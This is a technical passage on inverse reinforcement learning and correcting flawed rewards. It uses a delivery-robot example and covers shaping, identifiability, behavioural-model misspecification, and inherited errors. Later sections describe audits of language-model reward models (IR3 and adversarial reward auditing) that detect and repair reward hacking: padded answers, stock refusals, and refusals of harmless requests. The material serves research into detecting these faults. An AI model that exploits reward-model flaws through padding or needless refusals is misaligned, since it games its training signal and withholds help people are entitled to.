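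Designers use shaping to speed up training. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the same paper, gives an example in which a bicycle has to pass through four places in a row to reach a goal worth 100, and each earlier move costs 1. A designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. Going forward now earns 2 and going back costs 1, so the bicycle gains 1 from each round trip and can keep collecting reward without reaching the goal. Giving the four places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 avoids the problem. Moving forward still earns 2, but moving back costs 4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did before the bonus. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving towards its goal and not penalised for driving away, rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

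Reward shaping helps a designer but is a nuisance in IRL. If r explains the demonstrations, so does every shaped version of r, and a neural network may learn any of them.

### Why the choice among them matters

A shaped reward can fail when the environment changes. Suppose a network learns the delivery robot's true reward, but adds 5 for turning left at the corner into the lane on route B and subtracts 5 for leaving the lane at the far end. Route B still totals −6, so this reward fits the recordings as well as the true reward does. Then roadworks close the lane, and a diversion brings the robot back to the corner after 3 minutes. Each lap earns 5 − 3 = 2, so the robot circles the block without delivering the parcel.

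The bonus corresponds to a potential of 5 in the lane. A network whose only inputs are the state and the action learns to assign a reward of 5 to turning left, and it still assigns that reward when turning left no longer leads to the lane. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) use the same reasoning in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to explain why a reward that works perfectly in training can fail under new dynamics.

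A reward with only two weights, one for minutes and one for flower beds, cannot represent a bonus at a particular corner. The problem grows as the reward becomes more flexible, so it mostly affects deep networks.

### Watching experts under different conditions

Recordings from a second environment can remove much of the ambiguity. If the same perfect expert crosses a flower bed on another street to save 5 minutes, w must be less than 5, so the range shrinks from "more than 2" to between 2 and 5. Amin and Singh call this kind of uncertainty experimental, because better experiments can remove it. They give an algorithm that chooses which environments to observe the expert in. For a reward defined on d states and an accuracy of ε, it needs a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε), so doubling the number of states adds only a fixed number of environments. This assumes that the learner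 can set up any environment, but they also analyse weaker versions without that assumption.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found that demonstrations from two environments typically determine the reward up to a constant if the experts follow the maximum entropy model and their policies are fully known. The experts must share a reward but face different dynamics or have different discount factors, and the environments must differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains how they must differ in terms of shaping. The reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in the first environment gives the same result as shaping it with another potential in the second.

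Comparing experts with different discount factors can expose a false bonus. Suppose the lane takes one step to cross and the potential there is 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward adds 9 for entering the lane and subtracts 10 a step later. Discounted to the moment of entry, that loss is 9, so an expert with the same discount factor behaves as if the bonus did not exist. For an impatient expert with γ = 0.5, the discounted loss is only 5, so entering the lane would bring a net gain of 4. If recordings show that impatient experts favour the lane no more than they would under the true reward, the bonus is false. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this analysis to three experts and to two who differ only in their discount factors, but expert behaviour alone can never determine the reward's additive constant.

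A designer can't easily find two experts who differ only in patience, and can't measure patience directly. Changing the streets is more practical, and Villin and colleagues' method for choosing which environment to record next relies on changing the environment in this way.

### Separating reward from shaping with AIRL

Fu and colleagues tried to avoid the need for extra environments by restricting the form of the reward. Their method, AIRL, alternates between training a discriminator and improving the agent's policy, as GAIL does. Here D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert:

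D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a|s), so training has to fit only the networks g and h. The agent's reward for each step is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s).

At equilibrium, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, but in AIRL's formula this means exp(f) = π(a|s), so f is the logarithm of the expert's action probability. Experts at the corner turn towards route B 90% of the time, so f is −0.11 for turning and −2.30 for going straight on. The difference of 2.2 equals the gap between the two routes' total rewards when w is 4.2.

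On its own, f is still a poor reward to reuse. It measures how good an action is compared with what the expert would do on the training map, so it still gives route B a high reward when roadworks turn that route into a 40-minute detour. AIRL therefore splits f into two terms: h, which captures the long-term value of each place, and g, which captures the rest using only the current state. Fu and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions h equals the expert's value function and g equals the true reward, each up to a constant. The designer then discards h and keeps g.

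The conditions exclude quite a few practical tasks. The true reward must depend only on the state, so it can include a penalty for being in a flower bed but not one for braking hard, which is an action. The proof that g recovers the true reward also assumes that outcomes are predictable, that experts follow the maximum entropy model, and that training reaches its optimum.

A further condition is that every state must be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Suppose a robot moves on a grid of black and white cells, and every move takes it to a cell of the other colour. Then no black cell is linked to a white one. With γ = 0.9, a false reward of 9 on white cells and −10 on black ones cancels out over every white-black pair, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so training cannot detect it. If a later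 version of the robot can stand still, it will stop on a white cell and collect 9 at every step. Letting the robot stand still during training fixes this, because each cell then leads both to itself and to its neighbours, which links them.

Fu and colleagues tested transfer on two simulated tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the opening in the wall moved to the other side after training. In the other, a four-legged robot called the ant learned to run, and the researchers then disabled and shrank its two front legs. They retrained an agent from scratch on each learned reward in the changed environment and averaged the scores over five runs, where a higher score is better.

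| What the agent used in the changed environment | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward that depends only on the state | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward that depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied with GAIL, no retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

The unrestricted reward led the point along its old path, which was now blocked. With the state-only reward, it went around the other side and scored almost as well as with the true reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. But it scored only 41% of what an agent trained on the true reward achieved, so AIRL's reward transferred much better than its rivals' but still fell well short of the true reward.

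Restricting the reward to the current state can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. Trained on 50 demonstrations of a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one, probably because the true reward in that task depends on more than the current state. A designer may therefore have to choose between matching the demonstrations closely and getting a reward that transfers.

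All these demonstrations came from an agent trained on the true reward, so the experiments did not test how human mistakes affect AIRL.

### People's goals and their mistakes

Each method so far relies on a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how actions follow from the expert's reward, usually the maximum entropy model. But people also forget things, plan badly and underestimate risks, and these errors are often systematic.

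Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an algorithm could infer both a person's reward and their mistakes from their behaviour. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward and the *planner* p turns that reward into behaviour, including any biases. They assume the algorithm is given the person's exact policy π for every situation, so more demonstrations could not help. A pair explains the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

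For any reward whatever, some planner makes it fit. Consider an expert who always takes route B. All of these pairs predict exactly that behaviour:

- The expert dislikes flower damage and plans well.
- The expert wants nothing at all, and takes route B out of fixed habit.
- The expert wants only to perform the exact actions seen in the recordings, and does so.
- The expert loves crushing flowers and hates arriving on time, and always chooses the worst available option.

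An agent that optimised the last reward would do great damage. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever policy the agent follows, at least one reward that remains possible gives that policy at least half of the largest possible loss.

Scientists often deal with rival explanations of the same data by preferring the simplest, and the sensible explanation in this list does look simpler than the last one. The main result of the paper is that this does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Their argument runs as follows:

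1. Any pair that explains the person contains a description of the person's policy, because running the planner on the reward produces it. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
2. The "fixed habit" pair consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. The pair in which the person only wants to do what they did is almost as short. Both are close to the simplest explanation possible.
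3. To reverse a sensible pair, a program needs only two minus signs, one in the planner and one in the reward. A sensible explanation and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.
4. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each human bias is in each situation. This takes extra information that the policy doesn't contain, so the sensible pair is probably longer than the degenerate ones.

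They prove steps 2 and 3 for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short. Step 4 is a conjecture, which they support by citing experiments in which people from different cultures, and even the same people on different occasions, disagreed about what counts as rational. Step 3 doesn't depend on the conjecture and is enough to rule out simplicity as a way of finding the true reward.

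This ambiguity is worse than the one from reward shaping, because observing the person in more environments may not remove it. A reversed reward paired with a reversed planner still predicts the person's behavior correctly on every street.

### Where the missing assumption could come from

People infer what others want all the time, and their judgements of one another often agree, so the argument does not rule out such inference. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that observation alone does not supply, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and which behaviour is roughly rational. They therefore argue that an IRL method has to include such assumptions.

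Maximum entropy IRL assumes that people choose better options more often, which rules out the flower-crushing expert. The hand-written reward can also rule out some reward functions. For example, a designer who writes −1 per minute indicates that slow deliveries are bad, which excludes the reversed reward for time. This evidence comes from the designer's intentions rather than the experts' behaviour, and interpreting it requires a model of the designer, such as the one used in inverse reward design.

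Researchers can also model particular biases, such as putting too much weight on the near future, and infer their strength together with the reward. This works if they model the right biases. A biased expert can even be more informative than a perfect one when researchers know the type of bias, according to work by Chan and colleagues described in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). The careless trips on route A are a simple example of this.

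Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the planner (how a person turns a reward into behaviour) from demonstrations on many similar tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann, discussing an earlier version, identify two assumptions that make this possible. One is that people are close to noisily rational, so the learned planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to the data. The other is that the researchers already know the reward for some tasks, so the algorithm can learn the planner from behaviour on those tasks.

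In the delivery example, a known reward can be used to measure how strongly experts respond to differences in reward. Suppose one street has no flowers, so only speed matters there, and its two routes differ by two minutes. The standard model predicts that experts take the faster route 88% of the time. If they take it only 73% of the time, they respond half as strongly as in the standard model. Refitting the flower-bed penalty with this weaker response gives 2 + 2.2 / 0.5 = 6.4 minutes instead of 4.2. This correction is right only if experts make the same kind of mistakes on both streets, and they may be much more careful about flowers than about a two-minute delay.

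According to Hong and colleagues, the 2019 paper concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. This agrees with the theory, but it means the approach still needs some assumptions, though fewer.

### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

No model of human behaviour will ever be exact, so a designer needs to know how much a small error matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied this mathematically. The algorithm assumes a behavioural model f, while the person actually follows g. Even with perfect data, the algorithm ends up with a reward R_learned that satisfies

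f(R_learned) = g(R_true).

They then measure the distance between R_learned and R_true. Comparing the rewards' values directly would be misleading, since doubling a reward changes its values without changing any decisions. Their measure first removes shaping and other changes that cannot affect how a reward ranks policies, then rescales both rewards to the same size. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically, and it can be as large as 1.

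Their results are mostly discouraging. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same holds for the assumed dynamics. This is because a small error can multiply an arbitrarily large potential. Suppose the algorithm assumes γ = 0.9 and the potential in the lane is 1,000. The shaped reward adds 900 for entering the lane and subtracts 1,000 a step later, which is discounted to 900, so the two cancel. With γ = 0.91, the later loss is discounted to 910, so the 0.01 error creates a false penalty of 10 for entering the lane, more than twice the penalty for crossing flowers.

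The same applies to the dynamics. Suppose the robot skids on 10% of turns, and the learned reward adds 100 for a clean turn and subtracts 900 for a skid. These average to zero, but if the true skid rate is 11%, they average to −10.

Small errors in the observed policy can also be serious. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the error, no behavioural model that varies smoothly with the reward can guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is below the maximum of 1. Such errors can come from a wrong model or from a limited number of recordings. For example, when two routes take equally long, a person with a flower-bed penalty of 0.01 crosses the bed on 49.75% of trips, and a person with a bonus of 0.01 crosses it on 50.25%. Their rewards for flowers are exact opposites, but no realistic number of recordings would tell them apart.

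This last result is often less serious than it sounds. Both people in the example barely care which route the robot takes, so a wrong guess does them little harm. The results for discount factors and dynamics are more worrying, because in those cases a wrong guess may matter a great deal to the person.

The algorithm can also be misled if it assumes the wrong set of options for the expert. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that this error is sometimes catastrophic. Suppose 80% of the recorded trips came from experts who did not know that route A existed. If the remaining trips were split evenly between the two routes, route A still accounts for 10% of all trips. But the experts who knew about both routes were indifferent between them, so the right penalty is 2 minutes, not 4.2.

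Standard models such as maximum entropy IRL have a parameter for how consistent the expert is. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that a wrong value does no harm, because it only rescales the whole reward. This is no longer true when a designer corrects an existing reward and keeps part of it fixed. With −1 per minute fixed, the algorithm can't rescale everything, so a wrong assumption about consistency changes the flower-bed penalty relative to time. That is why the penalty moved from 4.2 to 6.4 on the evidence from the street without flowers.

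### Why other results are more hopeful

Hong and colleagues studied a similar question and reached a more optimistic conclusion, although they also began with a negative result. They prove that, for tasks with continuous actions, the inferred reward can have a very large error even when a person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model. Their proof uses a hypothetical person who deviates from the model at exactly the recorded actions. They consider such a person unlikely to exist, which seems right.

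They then make two assumptions. One is that only a single set of reward parameters θ best explains the data. The other is *strong log-concavity*, which limits how the probability of an action may change as the parameters change. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more popular again. Under these assumptions,

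average of (θ_inferred − θ_true)² ≤ (2/c) · (average modelling error).

The modelling error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over the states the person visits. It measures how badly the model predicts the person's actions. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. A model that predicts the person's actions more accurately therefore gives a tighter bound on the reward error.

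The limit can still be too loose to be useful. For the two delivery routes, c is the smallest value of (share taking route A) × (share taking route B) over the penalties considered. For penalties from 0 to 4.2, c is 0.09 and the factor 2/c is about 22. Experts with a penalty near 10 almost never take route A, so if the designer allows penalties up to 10, the factor rises to about 6,000.

Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in three small grid worlds, where simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too much about the near future. In a version of the game Lunar Lander, the simulated pilots either misjudged the effect of their engines or had not finished learning to fly. The researchers then collected flights from 10 real people, who tended to crash before reaching a landing pad off to one side, because they did not allow properly for gravity. In all these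 tests, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model came closer to the person's behaviour, and small errors in the model never caused disastrous errors in the reward.

Each experiment had one unknown number, which was the value of the goal in the grid worlds and the position of the landing pad in Lunar Lander. This explains much of the disagreement with Skalse and Abate, who let the reward be any function of states and actions. Their examples need a reward that can include a huge potential in the lane, which isn't possible when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad. The guarantees also differ, since Hong and colleagues bound an average error in the parameters, while Skalse and Abate require a worst-case guarantee on how the reward ranks policies.

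Skalse and Abate object that a unique best reward is rare in practice, that distance between parameters is a poor guide to behaviour, and that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues concede part of this. They treat ambiguity as a separate problem and give a simple navigation task in which log-concavity fails. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

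The number of things left to learn probably matters most when repairing a hand-written reward. A correction with a few named weights is closer to the setting that Hong and colleagues tested, while a neural network that replaces the whole reward is closer to the setting of the negative theorems. A designer can check a correction with few weights by refitting it with several plausible discount factors and levels of consistency. If the flower-bed penalty stays between 4 and 7 minutes, the uncertainty is manageable. However, a short list of weights can leave out the feature that matters.

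### Doing better than the people in the recordings

Sometimes the experts are not very good, and the designer wants an agent that surpasses them. Standard IRL fits a reward that makes the recorded behaviour nearly optimal, so it tends to reproduce the experts' faults. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) proposed T-REX to address this, using demonstrations ranked from worst to best. T-REX uses the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons to train a neural network that gives higher total reward to the better demonstrations. An agent then optimises that reward.

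Suppose three couriers deliver equally fast but cross three, two and one flower beds. Maximum entropy IRL would match their average of two. If someone ranks the trips by quality, the learned reward falls with each bed crossed, and an agent that optimises it will look for a route that crosses none. Brown and colleagues report that agents trained with T-REX, which learns from such rankings, often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration on simulated robots and Atari games. The method tolerated some errors in the ranking, and it also worked when the ranking came from watching a learner improve over time.

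The ranking supplies information about the reward that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behaviour alone. A courier who loved crushing flowers and planned badly could have produced the same three trips, but a person who ranks the trip that crushed one flower bed highest rules out a reward for crushing flowers. T-REX is therefore evidence about demonstrations combined with human judgement, and less about demonstrations alone. It also assumes that whatever separates good trips from bad ones still matters for trips better than the best recording. If the better couriers also drove more slowly, the network might learn to reward slowness, and the agent would then drive much more slowly than any courier did.

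Later work tried to obtain rankings without human judgement. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), Brown, Goo and Niekum cloned the demonstrator's policy, added increasing amounts of random noise to its actions, and ranked the noisier trajectories lower. This assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020), Chen, Paleja and Gombolay found that these rankings could teach the network a misleading reward. They instead fitted a curve to how performance falls as noise increases, and trained the reward to follow that curve. Both methods would fail on a courier who crosses the flower bed on every trip if random steering sometimes missed the flowers, because the noisier trips would then be better.

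## When does the learned reward inherit the errors of the original?

An *inherited error* is a fault in the hand-written reward that reappears in the learned one. This happens when the demonstrations contain the same fault. For example, if the hand-written reward wrongly allows crossing a flower bed, and the courier giving the demonstrations crosses it on every trip, the learned reward will allow it too. Such errors are easy to miss because the learned reward can fit the demonstrations well and also agree with the hand-written reward, which looks like confirmation that it is correct.

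There are five ways for an error to carry over:

- the hand-written reward guided or trained whoever made the recordings;
- a program computed some of the training labels from it;
- the learned reward can depend only on the features the designer listed;
- the fit starts from the hand-written reward, or a penalty holds it nearby;
- the recordings cover only situations the designer had already considered.

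### Experts who follow the robot's advice

Suppose the experts make their deliveries with a navigation screen that runs the robot's own planner. The planner uses −1 per minute, so it always recommends route A. On 70% of trips the experts simply follow the screen. On the other 30% they decide for themselves and take route B nine times in ten, as before. Route B's share of all trips is then 0.30 × 0.90 = 27%, and the fitted flower-bed penalty is

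w = 2 + ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ 1.0.

Route A now totals −5 and route B −6, so the robot still takes A. The experts care about flowers as much as they did when the fit gave 4.2, but the model cannot represent obedience, so it counts every obedient trip as evidence that flowers matter little.

The planner switches to route B only if the penalty w is above 2, which requires more than half of the trips to take B. With these experts, that cannot happen if more than 44% of trips follow the planner's advice. If only 40% do, w is about 2.2 and the updated planner recommends B. In the next round of recordings, 94% of trips take B, and refitting raises w to about 4.8, which is too high. Retraining on guided trips therefore makes whichever route the planner currently recommends look better than it is.

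Discarding every trip that matches the advice would leave only trips on route B, and no finite penalty fits those. The designer needs to know what share of trips follow the screen, which she could find out by recommending route B on a random sample of trips. B's share would rise from 27% to 97%, so 70% of trips follow the advice. Of the 30% that don't, the original 27% took route B, which is 90% of them and gives the penalty of 4.2. Recording some trips with the screen switched off would be simpler. If those trips look different from the guided ones, the guided ones are poor evidence about preferences.

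### Were the Google Maps drivers following directions?

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* used only trips from people using active navigation. The paper does not report how often they followed the suggested route, or which reward function produced that route. The guidance may have biased the learned reward, but this is an inference from how the researchers collected the data, and nobody has measured the effect.

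According to the appendix, they matched GPS points to roads with a statistical model and relied on experts with at least five years' experience of curating routing databases to clean the data. They also removed trips with loops, poor GPS quality or unusual length. None of these steps separates drivers who followed the suggested route from drivers who chose their own. The length filter could also introduce bias if some people deliberately take a much longer road that they prefer.

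Guidance does not seem to have determined every route. The hand-tuned reward exactly matched only about 43% of trips, so on most trips drivers departed somewhere from the route it ranked first. This figure does not measure how often drivers followed the app, because the experiment used fixed predictions of travel time, whereas a live app may respond to traffic and so could have shown a different route. Some drivers would also have taken the suggested route anyway. The gated road in Nottingham is better evidence, because enough drivers used it that fitting the reward to their trips overturned a heavy penalty.

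The accuracy results cannot settle the question either, because the validation trips came from the same two-week period and the same navigation mode as the training trips. A reward that had partly learned to copy the app's suggestions would therefore score better on them. The paper acknowledges that its learned reward will include some preferences that users do not hold, and attributes this to noisy and suboptimal routes in the data. A test on trips that people made without navigation would show how much of the improvement reflects their own preferences.

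### Demonstrations from an agent trained on the flawed reward

Because recording people is expensive, a designer may record a trained agent instead. If that agent learned from the hand-written reward, IRL will recover that reward, including its errors, and a better IRL method will only recover it more exactly. For example, a robot trained on −1 per minute with some randomness takes route A on 88% of trips. Fitting the flower-bed penalty to those trips gives 2 + ln(0.12 / 0.88) ≈ 0, so the learned reward also lacks a penalty for crossing the flower bed.

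*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of copying to audit language models. Developers often tune a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate network, the reward model, learns from human comparisons of answers and then scores the language model's answers. Reward models have faults, such as giving higher scores to longer answers, and tuning teaches the language model to exploit them. The flawed reward here is learned rather than hand-written, but an agent trained on it passes on its errors in the same way.

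The method assumes that an auditor can collect answers from the tuned model and from the version before tuning, but cannot see the reward model. It extends the maximum entropy model by starting from the untuned model's probabilities. For a prompt x and an answer y,

P_tuned(y|x) = P_base(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)) / Z(x).

If tuning made one answer ten times as likely compared with another, the first answer's reward must be higher by ln 10, or about 2.3. Z(x) adds up every possible answer to the prompt, so nobody can compute it directly. Beigi and colleagues avoid it with a *contrastive loss*. They take one answer from the tuned model and four from the untuned one, all to the same prompt, and train a reward network to pick out the tuned model's answer:

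loss = −log [ exp(R(x, y_tuned)) / Σ exp(R(x, y)) ],

where the sum covers all five answers. Z(x) is the same for all five, so it cancels, and so do the untuned model's probabilities. With one untuned answer instead of four, this would be the Bradley-Terry formula with the tuned model's answer always winning. A padded answer that exploits the reward model therefore counts as a win too, which is how its faults enter the copy. The loss leaves the reward undetermined by a constant for each prompt, so the reward can compare two answers to one question but not answers to different questions.

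Beigi and colleagues tested this by copying five existing reward models and comparing each copy with its original. The rank correlation between copy and original ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The paper's introduction gives at least 0.89 for every case, but only one of the five reaches that figure in the detailed results. The 10% of answers that each reward scored highest, where exploitation is most likely, overlapped by 89% to 93%. They also tuned a new model on each copied reward. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its answers to those of the original tuned model in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference. Training on the copied reward thus reproduces the behaviour that the original reward produced, including any flaws.

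### Finding the fault inside the copy

The copy is useful because the auditor can take it apart. The last layer of the reward network calculates the reward as a weighted sum of its inputs. Beigi and colleagues train a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites those inputs as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The reward then becomes a sum of separate contributions:

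R(x, y) ≈ c + Σ ωᵢ fᵢ(x, y),

where fᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present in the answer, ωᵢ is its fixed weight, and c is a constant. One feature might respond to repeated statements and another to correct reasoning.

To find which contributions to this sum are faults, the auditor needs examples of hacked answers, which score highly although people know they are bad. The method calculates each feature's average contribution on the hacked answers, subtracts its usual average and divides by its usual standard deviation. It flags a feature if the result is above 2 and the feature raises the reward on hacked answers. Suppose a padding feature usually contributes 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contributes 0.9 on hacked answers. Its result is 3, so the method flags it. A helpfulness feature that rises from 1.9 to 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.4, has a result of only 0.25,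 so the method keeps it.

In a test on excessive length, the method flagged 22 features, grouped into verbosity, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. In a test on excessive caution, it flagged 19, mostly for stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. The flagged features' combined contribution ranked a random hacked answer above a random ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the original reward.

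Beigi and colleagues then tried four repairs:

- *Remove* the flagged features and tune the model on the rest of the reward.
- *Subtract* the flagged contribution, so that the model loses reward for using those features.
- *Cap* the average flagged contribution, with a penalty that grows whenever the model exceeds the limit.
- *Select* the best of 16 answers to each prompt under the adjusted reward, and train the model to imitate those answers.

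| Method | Reward kept back for evaluation | Refusals of harmless requests | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning on the flawed reward | 3.52 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Strongest rival method | 3.95 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Remove | 4.21 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Subtract | 4.38 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Cap | 4.35 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Select | 4.12 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

Lower is better in the third column, and higher is better in the other two. Selection improved results less than the other repairs did, but it took only 5 to 10 GPU-hours, compared with 20 to 50 for the others.

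These large improvements came from the labelled examples of hacking. IRL produced an accurate copy of the flawed reward, and people had to identify what was wrong with it. The method needs about 100 to 500 such examples, and a designer who has never thought about flower beds won't have examples of trampled ones to label. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting the examples requires some idea of what hacking looks like.

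*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an automatic search for examples of reward hacking. One language model learns to produce answers that exploit a fixed reward model, while a second network, the auditor, learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. When developers later tune a model, it receives less reward for answers that the auditor flags. The method depends less on what people already know, but the auditor presumably learns little about exploits that the first model never finds.

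The simplest precaution for a designer who only wants a better reward is to record where each demonstration came from. A fitted penalty near zero for crossing the flower bed could mean that experts don't mind crossing it, or that the demonstrations came from a robot that had never been penalized for it.

### Labels computed from the hand-written reward

Human comparisons also take time, while a program can label thousands of pairs in seconds by adding up the hand-written reward. Researchers working on Atari games have computed such labels from the game's score. This is reasonable in an experiment that treats the score as the true reward, but when the goal is to correct the hand-written reward, the labels reproduce its errors in the training data.

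Suppose people compare the two delivery routes 200 times and prefer B in 90% of cases. To enlarge the dataset, the designer adds 800 comparisons labeled by a program that always picks the route with the higher hand-written reward, which is never B. Route B now wins 180 of 1,000 comparisons, and the fitted penalty falls from 4.2 to about 0.5. The larger dataset therefore gives a worse reward. A test on randomly chosen comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem, because the program would also have labeled about four-fifths of them.

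Computed labels can still help if training ends with human data. Wulfmeier and colleagues trained on computed labels first and then on the drivers' trajectories, which corrected mistakes such as stairs labelled as passable. A designer who mixes both kinds of label in one stage should mark each label's origin and test the reward on human labels alone. If the reward predicts the program's choices much better than people's choices, the computed labels are dominating the fit.

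### When the missing feature is still missing

Careful recordings and honest labels do not help if the learned reward cannot represent what the experts care about. Suppose IRL starts afresh but uses the designer's list of features, which contains only minutes. The experts still take the six-minute route nine times as often as the four-minute one. If v is the reward per minute, then

6v − 4v = ln 9, so v ≈ +1.1.

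The learned reward now gives the robot more reward for slower trips. It predicts the recorded trips perfectly because the slower route on that street is also the one without flowers. On a new street with no flower beds, where one route takes 4 minutes and another takes 10, the robot would prefer the 10-minute route by odds of 729 to 1. With the hand-written reward, it would have correctly preferred the 4-minute route. An inherited list of features can therefore produce a reward worse than the original.

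Recordings from a second street can reveal the problem. Suppose the flower bed there is on the slower route, which again takes 6 minutes, and the clear route takes 4. The experts almost always take the clear route. With equal numbers of trips from both streets, the best single value of v is about −0.1, which predicts that experts choose almost at random on both. But their choices are highly consistent, so the reward must be missing something.

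Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turned this idea into a test. Most IRL methods fix the parameter β, which describes how consistently a person follows the reward. Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the reward's weights θ:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · θ·Φ(τ)),

where Φ(τ) contains the feature totals of trajectory τ, and θ·Φ(τ) is its cost. They keep the overall size of θ fixed, since otherwise doubling θ and halving β would make no difference. If some weights explain the person's behaviour, those weights get a high β. If every possible set of weights gets a low β, the robot can stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the demonstration and keep its existing reward.

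In a test of this, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward could depend on efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop. When participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, confidence was low for every set of weights, which indicated that a feature was missing but not which one.

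The test was less reliable in two other cases. With a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that people cared about the laptop. The delivery robot's first street is misleading in the same way, because its +1.1 per minute comes with an acceptable β. The opposite error occurred with height above the table. The mathematically best path drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration gave no clear answer even though the robot had the right feature. Combining all 12 demonstrations solved the height problem, but only reduced the robot's confidence in the laptop case.

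Bobu and colleagues also adapted the test to physical corrections, when a person pushes a moving robot. They compare the push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and estimate

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the assumed cost of human effort. Someone who turns the cup upright, when the robot knows only about height, pushes much harder than the resulting change in height would require. The estimated β is then low, and the robot hardly changes its reward.

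In a study with 12 participants, this reduced the error in the robot's behaviour when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and made no significant difference when it had the feature. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes but did not rate the robot as better at completing the task. This would be expected, because the robot had only avoided learning something wrong, and someone still has to add the missing feature before it can learn the correct behaviour. Bobu and colleagues warn that a more flexible reward makes detection harder, because it can fit almost any single demonstration. A large neural network may therefore need many varied demonstrations before the mismatch can be detected.

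The Google Maps researchers compensated for missing features by learning a separate number for each road segment. Their appendix includes a road in Syracuse that is occasionally closed. A single number can make up for map data that wrongly discourages drivers from using the road, but it cannot represent that the road is open on some days and closed on others.

### What remains of the starting reward

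Starting from the hand-written reward can preserve its errors even when the data and features are good. In the earlier fit, the flower-bed penalty was only 1.99 after three steps, and it took a fourth step to raise it above 2, the level needed to change the robot's route. If the designer stops after three steps to avoid overfitting, the robot still takes route A.

A term that keeps the new reward close to the old one has a similar effect. Suppose the fit maximises the average log-likelihood per trip minus (κ/2)w², where κ sets the strength of the restraint. With κ = 0.1, the learned penalty is 2.6. With κ = 0.3, it is 1.6, which again leads to route A. If the designer instead applies a restraint of fixed strength to the total log-likelihood, it has less effect as more trips are recorded. A restraint that gives a penalty of 1.6 with ten trips gives about 4.1 with a thousand, provided the experts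 still take route B on 90% of them.

More data does not correct errors in states that neither the experts nor the model visits. The maximum entropy gradient is close to zero there, so the original reward value can remain after any amount of training. In a neural network, the value may still drift as training changes the shared weights, but this drift is not based on evidence about those states.

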